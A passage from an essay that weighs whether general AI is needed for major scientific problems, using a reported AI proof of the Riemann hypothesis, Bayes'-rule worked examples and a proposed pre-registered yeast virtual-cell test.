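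The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 passed neither of Hassabis's tests, because Claude helped to answer a question that Riemann had asked. Hassabis can say this without changing his criteria, because he told an audience in Davos ten months earlier that solving a conjecture wouldn't be enough. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after the move by AlphaGo that astonished Go players. When Manyika asked whether a moment like that could show that general AI had arrived, Hassabis answered that he would want the exhaustive tests as well.

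Still, proving a hard theorem also involves posing problems, because a mathematician has to think of intermediate statements that might be true and useful. These sometimes matter more than the theorem. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan saw real conceptual progress in the disproof because it introduced some small new abstractions. The Riemann proof may contain more of these, but mathematicians will need a long time to find them in millions of lines of code.

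The proof is also a problem for anyone who holds the necessity claim about mathematics. Either Claude isn't general AI, and the most famous problem in mathematics didn't need general AI, or it is, and Hassabis's standard is too strict. A defender can choose either answer, but should give the same one when Claude fails at something in biology.

### How much should one result change your mind?

A single success or failure rarely settles a claim like these, but it should change how confident people are. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

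P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / [P(E | N) × P(N) + P(E | not N) × P(not N)]

- N is the necessity claim, and P(N) is how likely someone thought it was before the result.
- E is the result, which here is that a specialised team builds a reliable virtual cell by an agreed date.
- P(E | N) is the probability of that result if the claim is true, and P(E | not N) is its probability if the claim is false.
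- P(N | E) is how likely the person should think the claim is after seeing the result.

Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and thinks that the team has a 0.05 chance of success if the claim is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. After a success, the probability of the claim is

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.225 ≈ 0.11.

All of these inputs are open to dispute. If N means that a virtual cell itself needs general AI, the team's success should be impossible when N is true, and the 0.05 only allows for mistakes, such as judges accepting an unreliable model. But if N means that at least one major problem needs general AI, a virtual cell may not be such a problem. In that case, the team's success would be nearly as likely if N were true as if it were false.

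| What changes | P(N) | P(E \| N) | P(E \| not N) | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| The person starts as a firm believer | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| N is about some major problem, not cells in particular | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| The team gets many more years | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With the original inputs, success should change the person's mind much more than failure, because the team would probably fail even if the claim were false. Failure becomes strong evidence only when the team has had enough time that it should have succeeded if the claim were false.

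Reliable probabilities are also hard to find. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters were still predicting it for 2035. Someone who applied Bayes' rule to their forecasts would have done correct arithmetic on very poor estimates.

### A test both sides could accept

A yeast cell would make a good test subject. Hassabis includes one in his plan for building up to a virtual cell, and it is complicated enough that success would impress most biologists. Its genes form about 18 million possible pairs, so experimenters can choose pairs that nobody has switched off together.

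| What to fix beforehand | A possible choice |
|---|---|
| Specialised group | Biologists and engineers, with models trained on biological data. Language models may write code for them but not choose hypotheses or experiments. |
| General group | The same budget, and the first system that an independent panel accepts as general AI by Hassabis's definition |
| Problem | Predict what happens to yeast in 1,000 new experiments that switch off pairs of genes or change its food |
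| Measure | Growth, gene activity and protein levels, each scored from 0 for predicting the average response to 1 for repeating the experiment. A group needs 0.9 on all three. |
| Date | The end of 2032 for the specialised group, and five years after the panel's decision for the general group |

The panel would need to judge the general system on subjects other than cell biology. If its test included modelling a cell, any system that passed would succeed at the problem by definition. Independent laboratories would run the experiments only after both groups had submitted their predictions. Requiring a high score on every measure would stop a group from ignoring the hardest one, as some teams did in the 2025 virtual cell contest.

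If the specialised group passes in time, the necessity claim is false for yeast. The sufficiency claim is false for yeast within the five-year limit if the general group hasn't passed by then. If the specialised group passes first, anyone who wanted a model of yeast would have been wrong to wait for general AI. But if a system qualifies in 2029, as Hassabis's latest forecast suggests it might, and its group passes a year later while the specialised group still hasn't passed, critics would have to accept that waiting was quicker.

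The test would also check the view that science mainly lacks data. Both groups could spend their money on experiments. If that view is right, the general group should need about as many measurements as the specialised group, and should gain little from its more intelligent system.

After the test, a defender could still say that yeast was too simple, and a critic could say that five years was too short. Both should raise these objections before the test begins, while they can still change its terms. They should also write down how likely they think each result is under each claim, so that everyone can later calculate how much the other side should change its view.
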